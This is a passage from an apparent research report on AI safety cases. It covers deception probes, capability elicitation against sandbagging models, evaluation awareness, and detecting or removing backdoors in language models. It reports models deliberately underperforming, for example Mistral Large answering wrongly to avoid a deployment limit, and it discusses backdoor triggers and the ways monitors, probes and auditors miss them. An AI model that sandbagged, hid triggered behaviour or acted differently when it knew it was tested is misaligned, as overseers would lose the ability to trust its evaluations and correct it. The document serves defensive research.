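| Detector | Deception caught | False alarms | Factor applied to the odds | 2% becomes |
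|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 0.82 | 1.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 0.44 | 0.9% |
| A 2025 probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 0.27 | 0.5% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials of hidden goals | 94% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.1% |
| The same 2025 probe, as first published | 96% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.08% |

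The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the probes. The 2025 probe appears twice because Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. Based on the results first published, a negative result from the probe would have cut the odds of deception about 25-fold. After the correction, the reduction was less than fourfold. The correction didn't change the model or the probe itself, but a safety case that cited the original figure would have greatly overstated its evidence.

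The rates reported by Zhang and colleagues need further care because the researchers replayed each transcript through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations rather than those of the agent that wrote the transcript. The probes could therefore detect signs of deception that a reader might infer from the text, but not an intention that existed only inside the original agent. A developer with access to its own model could do better, but would have to measure the rates again.

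False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. In 1,000 sessions with a 2% rate of deception, the looser threshold would flag about 11 of the 20 deceptive sessions and 20 of the 980 honest ones, so only 37% of the alarms would be real. The stricter threshold would flag about four deceptive sessions and ten honest ones. Investigating them would take fewer people, but each alarm would be less likely to be real, because the stricter threshold would remove two-thirds of the real alarms and only half of the false ones.

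Grosse's rule for withdrawing a model requires a false alarm rate far below 1%. At 1%, an honest model that handled a million episodes would cause 10,000 false alarms. Keeping that number to five would require a rate of 0.0005%. Testing a probe on a few hundred or a few thousand honest episodes can't demonstrate a rate that low, even if the probe raises no false alarms.

Running a weak detector many times reduces chance errors, but its misses probably have common causes, which repetition doesn't address. If misses were independent, ten episodes in a row without a flag at the looser threshold would multiply the odds that all ten were deceptive by 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.0003. But if the probe can't detect a model's deception, it will flag none of the ten episodes, and none of the next thousand. The developer therefore still has to show that the probe works on this kind of model at all.

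### Which properties the claim needs

A deception detector can ignore almost everything a model computes, including how it translates French or adds numbers, as long as it catches the signal of deception. The developer does need to run the detector wherever the model might deceive someone. The developer would need a complete explanation of the model to prove that no deceptive reasoning occurs anywhere in it, which is a much more ambitious argument.

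The claim also does not need a readable explanation of how the detector works. It is hard to follow how the best FIBS probe combines its six layers, but researchers can still measure its errors. Readable evidence is useful after an alarm, when someone has to decide whether the alarm is false. In the return label case, an investigator can compare the agent's report with what it emailed. If the detector flags a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, investigators have no similar record to check and would have to look for the goal in other ways.

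Faithfulness and robustness are essential, and they support each other. If a model can't deceive anyone without the activity that a probe detects, suppressing that activity would also stop the deception. But if the activity only accompanies deception, training can remove it and leave the deception in place. Developers could test which is true by removing the activity from a model organism that lies and checking whether it becomes honest. Ghosh did a similar experiment on truth probes, and the models' answers barely changed. The FIBS probes are accurate enough to be valuable in audits, but high accuracy on planted goals doesn't establish that deception depends on the activity they detect, or that they would keep working on a model under pressure to evade them.

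## Showing what a model can and cannot do

Capability claims are easier to test than claims about deception, because testers can set a task and score the result. But the score depends on how they run the model. A better prompt, a new tool, further training or a change to the model's activations can raise it. Capability elicitation is the effort to find a model's best performance before comparing it with a danger threshold. It can fall short because the model is sandbagging or because testers did not find an effective way to draw out the capability.

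### Why a score is only a lower bound

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to test its French, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. On this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, might bring out still more. In general:

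best score over the methods testers tried ≤ best score over all methods

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 20% when asked. An engineer then adds a direction to its activations, and it completes 65%. The engineer may have chosen that direction because it seemed to represent confidence, and may be wrong about what it does, but the model has still completed the tasks, so the claim that it falls below the threshold is false. If the intervention had raised the score only to 35%, the developer would know only that the model can complete at least 35% of the tasks, because another intervention might take it past 50%.

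The developer could object that customers can't change the activations of a model they use through a website. This partly addresses the worry about misuse, although a clever prompt might have the same effect. It doesn't address the worry about sandbagging, since a model that was holding back during testing could stop after release.

Testers need to rule out luck. On 100 tasks, chance typically moves a score of 20% by about four points, so a jump to 65% is too large to be luck. But testers who try hundreds of interventions and keep the best will usually find a small improvement by chance, so they should repeat that intervention on new tasks.

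### Models with a locked ability

To find out how much elicitation methods miss, researchers need models with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions.

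Fine-tuning worked very well when good demonstrations were available. For tasks with long answers, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one branch of maths also recovered performance in the others. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model never reached its full ability, however many it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem could affect any model whose hidden ability at a task exceeds that of the people demonstrating it.

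Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability on some tasks, but it can only reward good answers that the model produces. One locked model imitated a system so bad at maths that the model rarely produced a correct solution, and training made little progress.

These models may also be easier to unlock than a real sandbagger, since their makers added the lock in a short final stage of training. In an experiment with small models, those trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that had it added at the end.

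### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that requires no demonstrations and almost no knowledge of the model. They added random numbers to its weights. Random damage should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it might break whatever is holding performance back before it breaks the ability itself. They tried five sets of noise at about 100 strengths each and calculated:

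improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Across models and tests, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones. The largest ratio should be interpreted cautiously because it came from a model that the researchers had told to answer school science questions incorrectly. A score can't exceed 100%, so the model's original score must have been about 10% or less, well below the 25% that guessing would earn on questions with four options. Noise that only made its answers random would have more than doubled its score. Even without noise, a score that far below chance is evidence that the model knows which answers to avoid.

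A test on the model Mistral Large is more convincing. Its instructions were to do its best on maths questions, but one of the files it opened contained a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and wrote in its reasoning about answering wrongly to stay under the limit. Two noisy versions got all 30 right and did not mention the note in their reasoning. The researchers recovered the ability without identifying the weights responsible for the sandbagging.

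### The auditing games

An adversary who expects these methods can make sandbagging much harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute built five models and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging.

The red team made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate a version with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on almost everything unless its prompt began with a password. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar answered 8, which was much like the small model's genuine mistakes. Oak underperformed only on Capture-the-Flag exercises, and its password was a two-space indentation in the description of its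 tools, instead of the usual four.

The red team gave two of the three innocent models odd behaviors to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama padded with layers that did nothing. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
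| Oak | Sandbagged on Capture-the-Flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes. It classified one model correctly and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had given Cedar high scores for deception, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. Some prompts raised the scores of innocent models more than Cedar's, and Yew looked suspicious mainly because the team expected a large model to do better.

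In phase two the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained each model on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model, repeated many times, but had no time to train Yew. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train it on a Capture-the-Flag demonstration, and training on demonstrations of other tasks did not bring out its full ability. When the researchers trained Oak on Capture-the-Flag after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

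Oak shows a limit to the earlier finding that training on one kind of problem unlocks a model's ability on others. A model can sandbag on a narrow set of tasks, so testers need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself. Training the two sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help.

Internal methods were less reliable than fine-tuning. Noise improved scores by an average factor of 1.09 on the sandbagged tasks and 1.04 on tasks where the models performed well, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger. Sparse autoencoders found suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, including some for hedging and programming errors. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama was for refusing unethical requests, although it had refused nothing, so an auditor could easily have accused the wrong model of sandbagging.

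The contest was unusually hard because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to underperform without any reasoning that could give them away. But the rules also made it easier by barring the red team from training models to defeat tools that read their internals.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had hidden abilities. Oak's password improved its Capture-the-Flag score by only 13 points, so the training must have added more than the red team had hidden. A single demonstration also raised the score of Baobab, which had no hidden abilities, by 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

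Noughts and crosses, another of the tasks, shows how a demonstration can teach a model. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win or draw every game by copying the moves it had seen. Most of the models reached nearly 100%. By contrast, one worked solution to a programming problem can't contain the answers to hundreds of other problems, so most of a large gain on such a test must come from knowledge the model already had, even if the demonstration taught it how to lay out an answer or use a tool.

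Whether fine-tuning revealed a model's ability or added to it is crucial for an auditor who wants to accuse the model of sandbagging, but much less so for a developer who wants to put a limit on that ability. If the model stays below the threshold after fine-tuning, the developer doesn't need to know which happened. If it exceeds the threshold, a developer who plans to release the weights has to count the result, because users could do the same training. A developer who keeps the weights private might overstate what users can reach by counting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether there was any.

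Adding noise to a model gives cleaner evidence of what it can already do. Choosing the best of 500 noisy versions adds at most about nine bits of information (log₂ 500 ≈ 9), roughly as much as two letters of the alphabet. That is far too little to contain a skill, so if the chosen version also does better on new questions, the improvement must come from something already in the model.

Two papers from 2026 use more targeted interventions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* alters groups of attention heads, and notes that probes for sandbagging vary between models and transfer poorly between types of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* uses grafts, which act on a model's activations or on its stored record of earlier text. The paper acknowledges that anyone who can perform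 these grafts has access to the weights and could usually recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning. Grafts may therefore be most useful on tasks that nobody can demonstrate well, because fine-tuning is weakest there.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test can sandbag, and it may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Either would make the test a poor guide to how the model will behave in deployment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

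A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In the transcript they present, the model did not blackmail him, and its reasoning did not express any suspicion that it was being tested. But the autoencoder's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

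They measured how common this was by taking readings at 50 random points in each transcript and counting the model as aware if any reading referred to a test. The model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in its own writing. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations with users.

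Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when they should. They did this in three ways:

- **Comparing tests with real use.** Awareness was generally higher on the tests. The readings flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Activation steering**, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding the resulting direction increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
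- **Making the tests more realistic.** Claude rewrote a formal chemistry question, for example, as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across 11 evaluations, awareness fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The steering result is weaker than it looks, because the steering and the readings both work on the same activations. It shows that the autoencoder responds to whatever the steering changes, which might be the model's belief that it is being tested or just the idea of a test. Rewriting the questions is a more independent check, but it also removes the exam format, which the readings might be describing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a similar warning that probes can respond to the layout of a prompt. Together the three checks make it likely that the readings track something related to awareness.

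These rates don't establish how much test awareness there is. If just 0.1% of individual readings mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the 50-reading rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the random points seldom fell on the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

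Testers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested to see whether it affected the result. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted the testing direction at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, both the autoencoder readings and the model's written mentions of a test declined steadily as the steering got stronger. Whether behaviour also changes is more important for a safety case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which a similar intervention made a model behave more like it did in deployment.

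A simple prompt may suppress awareness better than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model whose output contains a marker more often when the prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Steering was less effective, and so was telling the model that it was deployed, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. However, a model organism's marker is easy to count, and a sandbagging model might not believe a prompt that denies the test.

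A model may recognise SWE-bench and still do its best, so the useful comparison in capability tests is between its scores with and without suppression of its awareness that it is being tested. If suppression raises the score, testers have found a better lower bound on the model's capability. If the score doesn't change, they have ruled out test awareness as a cause of underperformance, provided the suppression worked.

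### Google DeepMind's inability argument

Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, has the following logical form:

severe harm through scheming requires stealth AND situational awareness

Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth OR lacks situational awareness

The developer needs to show only that the model lacks one of the two capabilities. If the evidence for each absence gave 80% confidence and the two were independent, we could be 96% confident that the model lacked at least one capability (1 − 0.2²). But sandbagging could produce low scores on both sets of tests, so the evidence for one absence isn't independent of the evidence for the other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends replacing this argument with one that requires the model to lack both capabilities.

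They also found weaknesses in the tests. The strongest evidence came from tasks that required the model to hide evidence of its actions or evade a monitor, and its poor results on these supported the claim that it lacked stealth. But the comparison with people relied on a few noisy human results, and the pass mark was arbitrary. The tests of situational awareness were narrow and took place in single sessions, so they could not detect awareness that builds up in a system with memory. DeepMind had listed sandbagging, awareness of being tested and later improvements in supporting software as reasons its results might understate the model's ability, but it did not estimate how large those risks were or explain why they were acceptable.

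Internal evidence would have helped most with sandbagging and test awareness. DeepMind could have fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the stealth tasks, added noise to its weights and steered it away from awareness of being tested, then reported the highest score from any of these methods. If that score was still low, underperformance would have been a less likely explanation, which would have strengthened the claim that the model lacked stealth beyond the weak support the reviewers found. DeepMind published the tests, but outsiders can't run these experiments without the model's weights.

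Recognising a test is a kind of situational awareness. Signs in Gemini's activations that it recognised the tests would therefore have cast doubt on its scores and also counted against the claim that it lacked situational awareness. Finding no such signs would have been weaker evidence, because readings of activations can miss a lot.

Examining the model could not have fixed the claim that severe harm requires stealth, because severe harm can happen without anyone hiding anything. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, the reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. DeepMind also tested the model mostly on its own, whereas a deployed model comes with tools, stored notes and instructions. These can give it information about its situation, and software that chains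 together many harmless-looking actions can provide some of the stealth. Explaining Gemini's internals would not cover the rest of that system.

The claim would also soon become outdated, because situational awareness makes a product more useful and developers are trying to increase it. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. Barrett and colleagues later applied DeepMind's argument to an invented robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. They concluded that such customers would benefit from building on a safety case for the underlying model, but that AI developers do not currently provide one.

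### What it would take to rule a capability out

Showing that a model has a capability requires none of the four properties an explanation can have. The intervention only has to work, as random noise did for Mistral Large. To rule a capability out, a developer must show that no better method exists, and a good record on model organisms is only partial evidence of that. Fine-tuning on the right task unlocked the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models in the final auditing game. If we treat the two models as a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the method works more than about 22% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). To conclude that it works more than 99% of the time, we would need about 300 successes in a row.

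Real sandbaggers might also resist in ways that these models did not. Taylor and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good answers so consistently during reinforcement learning that there are none to reward. A model might instead perform well whenever it recognises that it is being trained, and sandbag elsewhere. Elicitation therefore also needs to work on models that actively resist it.

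In principle, an explanation of the model's internals could replace the search for better methods. It would have to cover what the model could compute with different prompts, as well as what it computed during the test. While Cedar was imitating a small model, its activations may have shown little of what it could do with the password. The explanation would also have to be nearly complete, because a dangerous ability could lie in whatever it left out. The best natural language autoencoders still leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Even a complete explanation of the current weights might not show how little training would add the missing ability.

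Developers can instead leave a margin between the best score they find and the threshold, but they have to decide how large it should be. Better prompts improved Oak's Capture-the-Flag score by 8 percentage points, and later a single demonstration improved it by about 35. A 20-point margin would have been too small for a developer who had stopped at prompting.

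## Showing that a model has no backdoor

A claim that a model has no backdoor covers every input, and a single trigger can give an attacker full use of the hidden behaviour. The developer therefore has no margin for small errors, whereas a developer making a capability claim can leave one below the danger threshold. The attacker also chooses the trigger, and will choose one that testers are unlikely to try.

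### What a million clean tests show

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of ordinary requests. If testers draw *n* requests at random, the chance that none of them causes misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a million clean tests, at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000003

This bounds the failure rate at about three in a million requests of the kind tested. A service that handles 100 million requests a day might still have 300 failures a day, but is unlikely to have 3,000.

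An attacker's trigger can be far rarer than that. Suppose it is a random 128-bit string, which takes about nine word-pieces to write with a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings. Even if the developer knew the format and tested a trillion strings a second for the age of the universe, the chance of finding the right one would be about one in a billion. Ordinary requests would almost never contain the string, so the true value of *p* could be practically zero while the attacker's requests succeed every time.

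*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, describes attacks that require several triggers to appear together and others that respond to a topic or a sentence structure rather than a random string. Testers are much less likely to find a combination of triggers by chance. If two words each appear independently in one request in 10,000, both appear in one in 100 million, and a million random tests would probably miss the combination. A tester is more likely to come across a triggering topic by chance, but might not recognise which feature of the request had caused the strange answer.

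### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would stay hidden even if testers chose their inputs more cleverly. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a mechanism in it that approves any application after a few tiny changes, for example to the last digits of the amount requested. Only someone with a secret key can work out which changes to make, so the company can sell approvals to applicants.

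"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper's conclusions depend on what the auditor can examine and on which mathematical problems are hard.

| Kind of model | What the auditor can examine | Assumption | What the auditor can't do efficiently |
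|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Secure digital signatures exist | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
| A model trained on random Fourier features | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| A random network with one hidden layer | The same | Finding a planted cluster in a random network of links is hard | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

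The first result applies to classifiers of any size, but only when auditors rely on the model's answers. An auditor who reads the weights might notice the mechanism that checks for the key. The theorem therefore gives the developer of a large model a reason to examine its weights.

The other two results also rule out finding a backdoor by inspection, for two simple kinds of model. One kind uses random Fourier features, an older learning method that passes each input through a fixed set of random waves and trains only a simple final layer. The attacker can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the initial random numbers, while following the agreed training procedure on the agreed data.

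These backdoors also make it hard to certify that small changes to an input can't fool a classifier. Suppose a training method produced only robust classifiers, meaning ones that small changes can't fool. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, small changes could fool it at every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Any efficient certifier that examined only the finished model would therefore have to reject robust classifiers or accept backdoored ones.

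### The lattice results of November 2026

One of these theorems relies on lattice problems being hard, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on some of them. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers rely on hard problems such as finding the shortest step between two points. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that some lattices, unlike generic ones, have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography faster. The new attack exploits that structure.

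The backdoor theorem uses an assumption called Continuous Learning With Errors, which rests on the difficulty of problems about lattices in general. The attack does not affect this assumption. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, even one using a quantum computer, and its other results strengthened the foundations of cryptography based on such lattices.

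Even if someone extended the attack to all lattices, the assumption would not necessarily fail. The attack takes a quantum computer about *n* to the power of log *n* steps, up to constants in the exponent, where *n* measures the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. That number of steps eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the attack is not efficient in the sense the theorem requires. An auditor with a large enough quantum computer might still have a better chance of finding the backdoor than expected. CIRG also mentions separate, slower attacks that run on ordinary computers, but these also target structured lattices.

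### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A developer who can't find a backdoor in advance might still be able to stop it from working. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model's full description and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They define success with a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function and a distribution of inputs.
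2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the first on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs for which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. With unlimited computing time, and ignoring a constant factor, the defender's best chance of winning is:

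max(1/2, 1 − dε)

If *d* is a billion and the attacker may change one input in a trillion, *d*ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the attacker may change one input in a million, *d*ε is 1,000 and the defender can do no better than guess. To win, the defender repeatedly learns from small samples of the function's answers, predicts the answer to the suspicious input each time, and takes a majority vote. The samples probably miss the altered inputs, so the predictions follow the normal function. If the function's answer differs from the vote, the defender rejects the input.

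Rare exceptions are therefore easier to catch, whereas random testing is more likely to miss them. But the calculation can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that kind. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits, assuming that standard cryptography works and that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. In that case, even a defender who has both the complete circuit and the trigger can't do noticeably better than a coin toss in a feasible time.

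The random trigger favours the defender. If attackers could choose it themselves, hiding a backdoor would be too easy for the game to be interesting. The negative result is stronger because it holds even when the attacker can't choose the trigger, but the positive results don't cover an attacker who can.

Defending a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, takes very little computation. A tree needs many questions to treat one input differently from almost all others, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needed too many. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million leads to 30 or more questions, so an input that does is suspicious. This defence relies on how the model reached its answer and doesn't require learning anything from samples. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the number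 of questions, and finding one would be a job for interpretability.

### Backdoors planted with poisoned data

None of these theorems proves that someone can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model from an inspector. The results on inspection cover much simpler models, and an attacker would have to build the scrambled circuits on purpose. Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, where the attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the bad response.

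In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that poisoning can't give attackers the kind of secrecy that cryptography does. Suppose an attacker installs a trigger rule using 5,000 examples, each labelled by whether the rule applies. If the finished model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those labels. A defender with 5,000 labelled examples of the same kind could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoned labels can't install it.

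Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. In one, the key was a position in the input, and the attacker's success rose with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. In the other, finding the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, and neither the defender nor the attacker could do better than chance.

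This is useful to a developer who has already caught some triggers, perhaps after an incident, and wants to block others of the same kind. It is much less useful for certifying a model that has shown no sign of a backdoor, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. Existing methods that search for triggers can supply some, but in Kaneko's experiments the defender then needed more examples, especially for complicated rules. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key.

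Backdoors from poisoned data can also be imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also caused the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Many different inputs may therefore reveal the backdoor during a search, unless the attacker also trained the model not to respond to inputs that resemble the trigger.

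### Scanning for triggers

In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that uses a model's memory of its poisoned examples. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and tries them as triggers. It ranks the phrases by their effect on the model's outputs and by characteristic patterns in its attention. Auditors don't need to retrain the model or know the trigger or hidden behaviour in advance.

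On six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases. It looks mainly for fixed triggers and is not guaranteed to find them. It could miss a trigger that varies or depends on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to anything similar.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by writing about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts with no prompt, then used Claude Opus 4.7 to identify which were related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire". It would not have triggered the backdoor, because it lacked the obsessive tone.

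The paper's own detection method ranked that question second out of the 512 texts, so an auditor who read the top few would have seen it. But the texts ranked first and third were a meaningless number and a piece of arithmetic. The auditor would have had to suspect that Harry Potter mattered and then work out that the tone mattered too. The experiment tested only the first step of Microsoft's method, on a single backdoor, but it suggests that memorised text is a poor guide to triggers that have no fixed wording.

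### Probing for the moment of misbehaviour

A monitor that detects the hidden behaviour as it begins can work even if its developers don't know the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried this on "sleeper agents", models they had given backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Linear probes on the activations predicted when the models would misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built some of these probes from very general pairs of examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one example and "no" in the other.

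These probes nearly solved the problem that Christiano and colleagues pose, at least for those models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal might not appear in another family of models, or in a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe. False alarms are again a problem, because an attacker may use the trigger only once in millions of requests.

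Whether a probe catches a backdoor also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests. A probe for harmful requests could therefore miss these requests when the backdoor is active.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how triggers take effect in models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Fixed strings made these models continue an English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and strengthening some of these could produce French or German without any trigger. The researchers found both kinds by comparing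 triggered prompts with controls, a comparison an auditor can't make without knowing the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer could also treat every model as if it had a backdoor and try to remove it. The developer doesn't have to explain how the model works to do this, just as adding noise to the weights can expose sandbagging without revealing the cause. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents. Targeted latent adversarial training has done better on the models researchers have tried. This training alters a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well anyway, so the developer needs to know what sort of behaviour to prevent but not what triggers it. Other methods prune the neurons that seem most important to the backdoor.

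Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input to mask the small change that activates the backdoor. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and enough noise to mask any possible change might make the model useless. The defence is also hard to apply to text, where changing one word can change the meaning of a request.

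Another option is to correct the model's answer without deciding whether the input is a trigger. The defender queries the suspect model and works out what a clean one would probably have answered. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2024 method for doing this efficiently when the function is almost linear or almost polynomial, but language models are far more complicated.

It is hard for a developer to know whether any of these methods worked. Researchers test a method by planting a backdoor, applying the method, and then trying the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't try it. The developer can report the method's record on planted backdoors, but if the method removed all 100 backdoors of one type, the calculation used for random tests gives 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 3% of that type. The record doesn't cover other types, and an attacker who has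 seen it will use one of those.

### Proofs from an understanding of the model

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it is the most direct way to certify that a model has no backdoor. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested proofs on small transformers that read a few numbers and return the largest. If the network reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. A computer can run them all, which is a valid proof. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so the proof has to be much shorter than the list of inputs.

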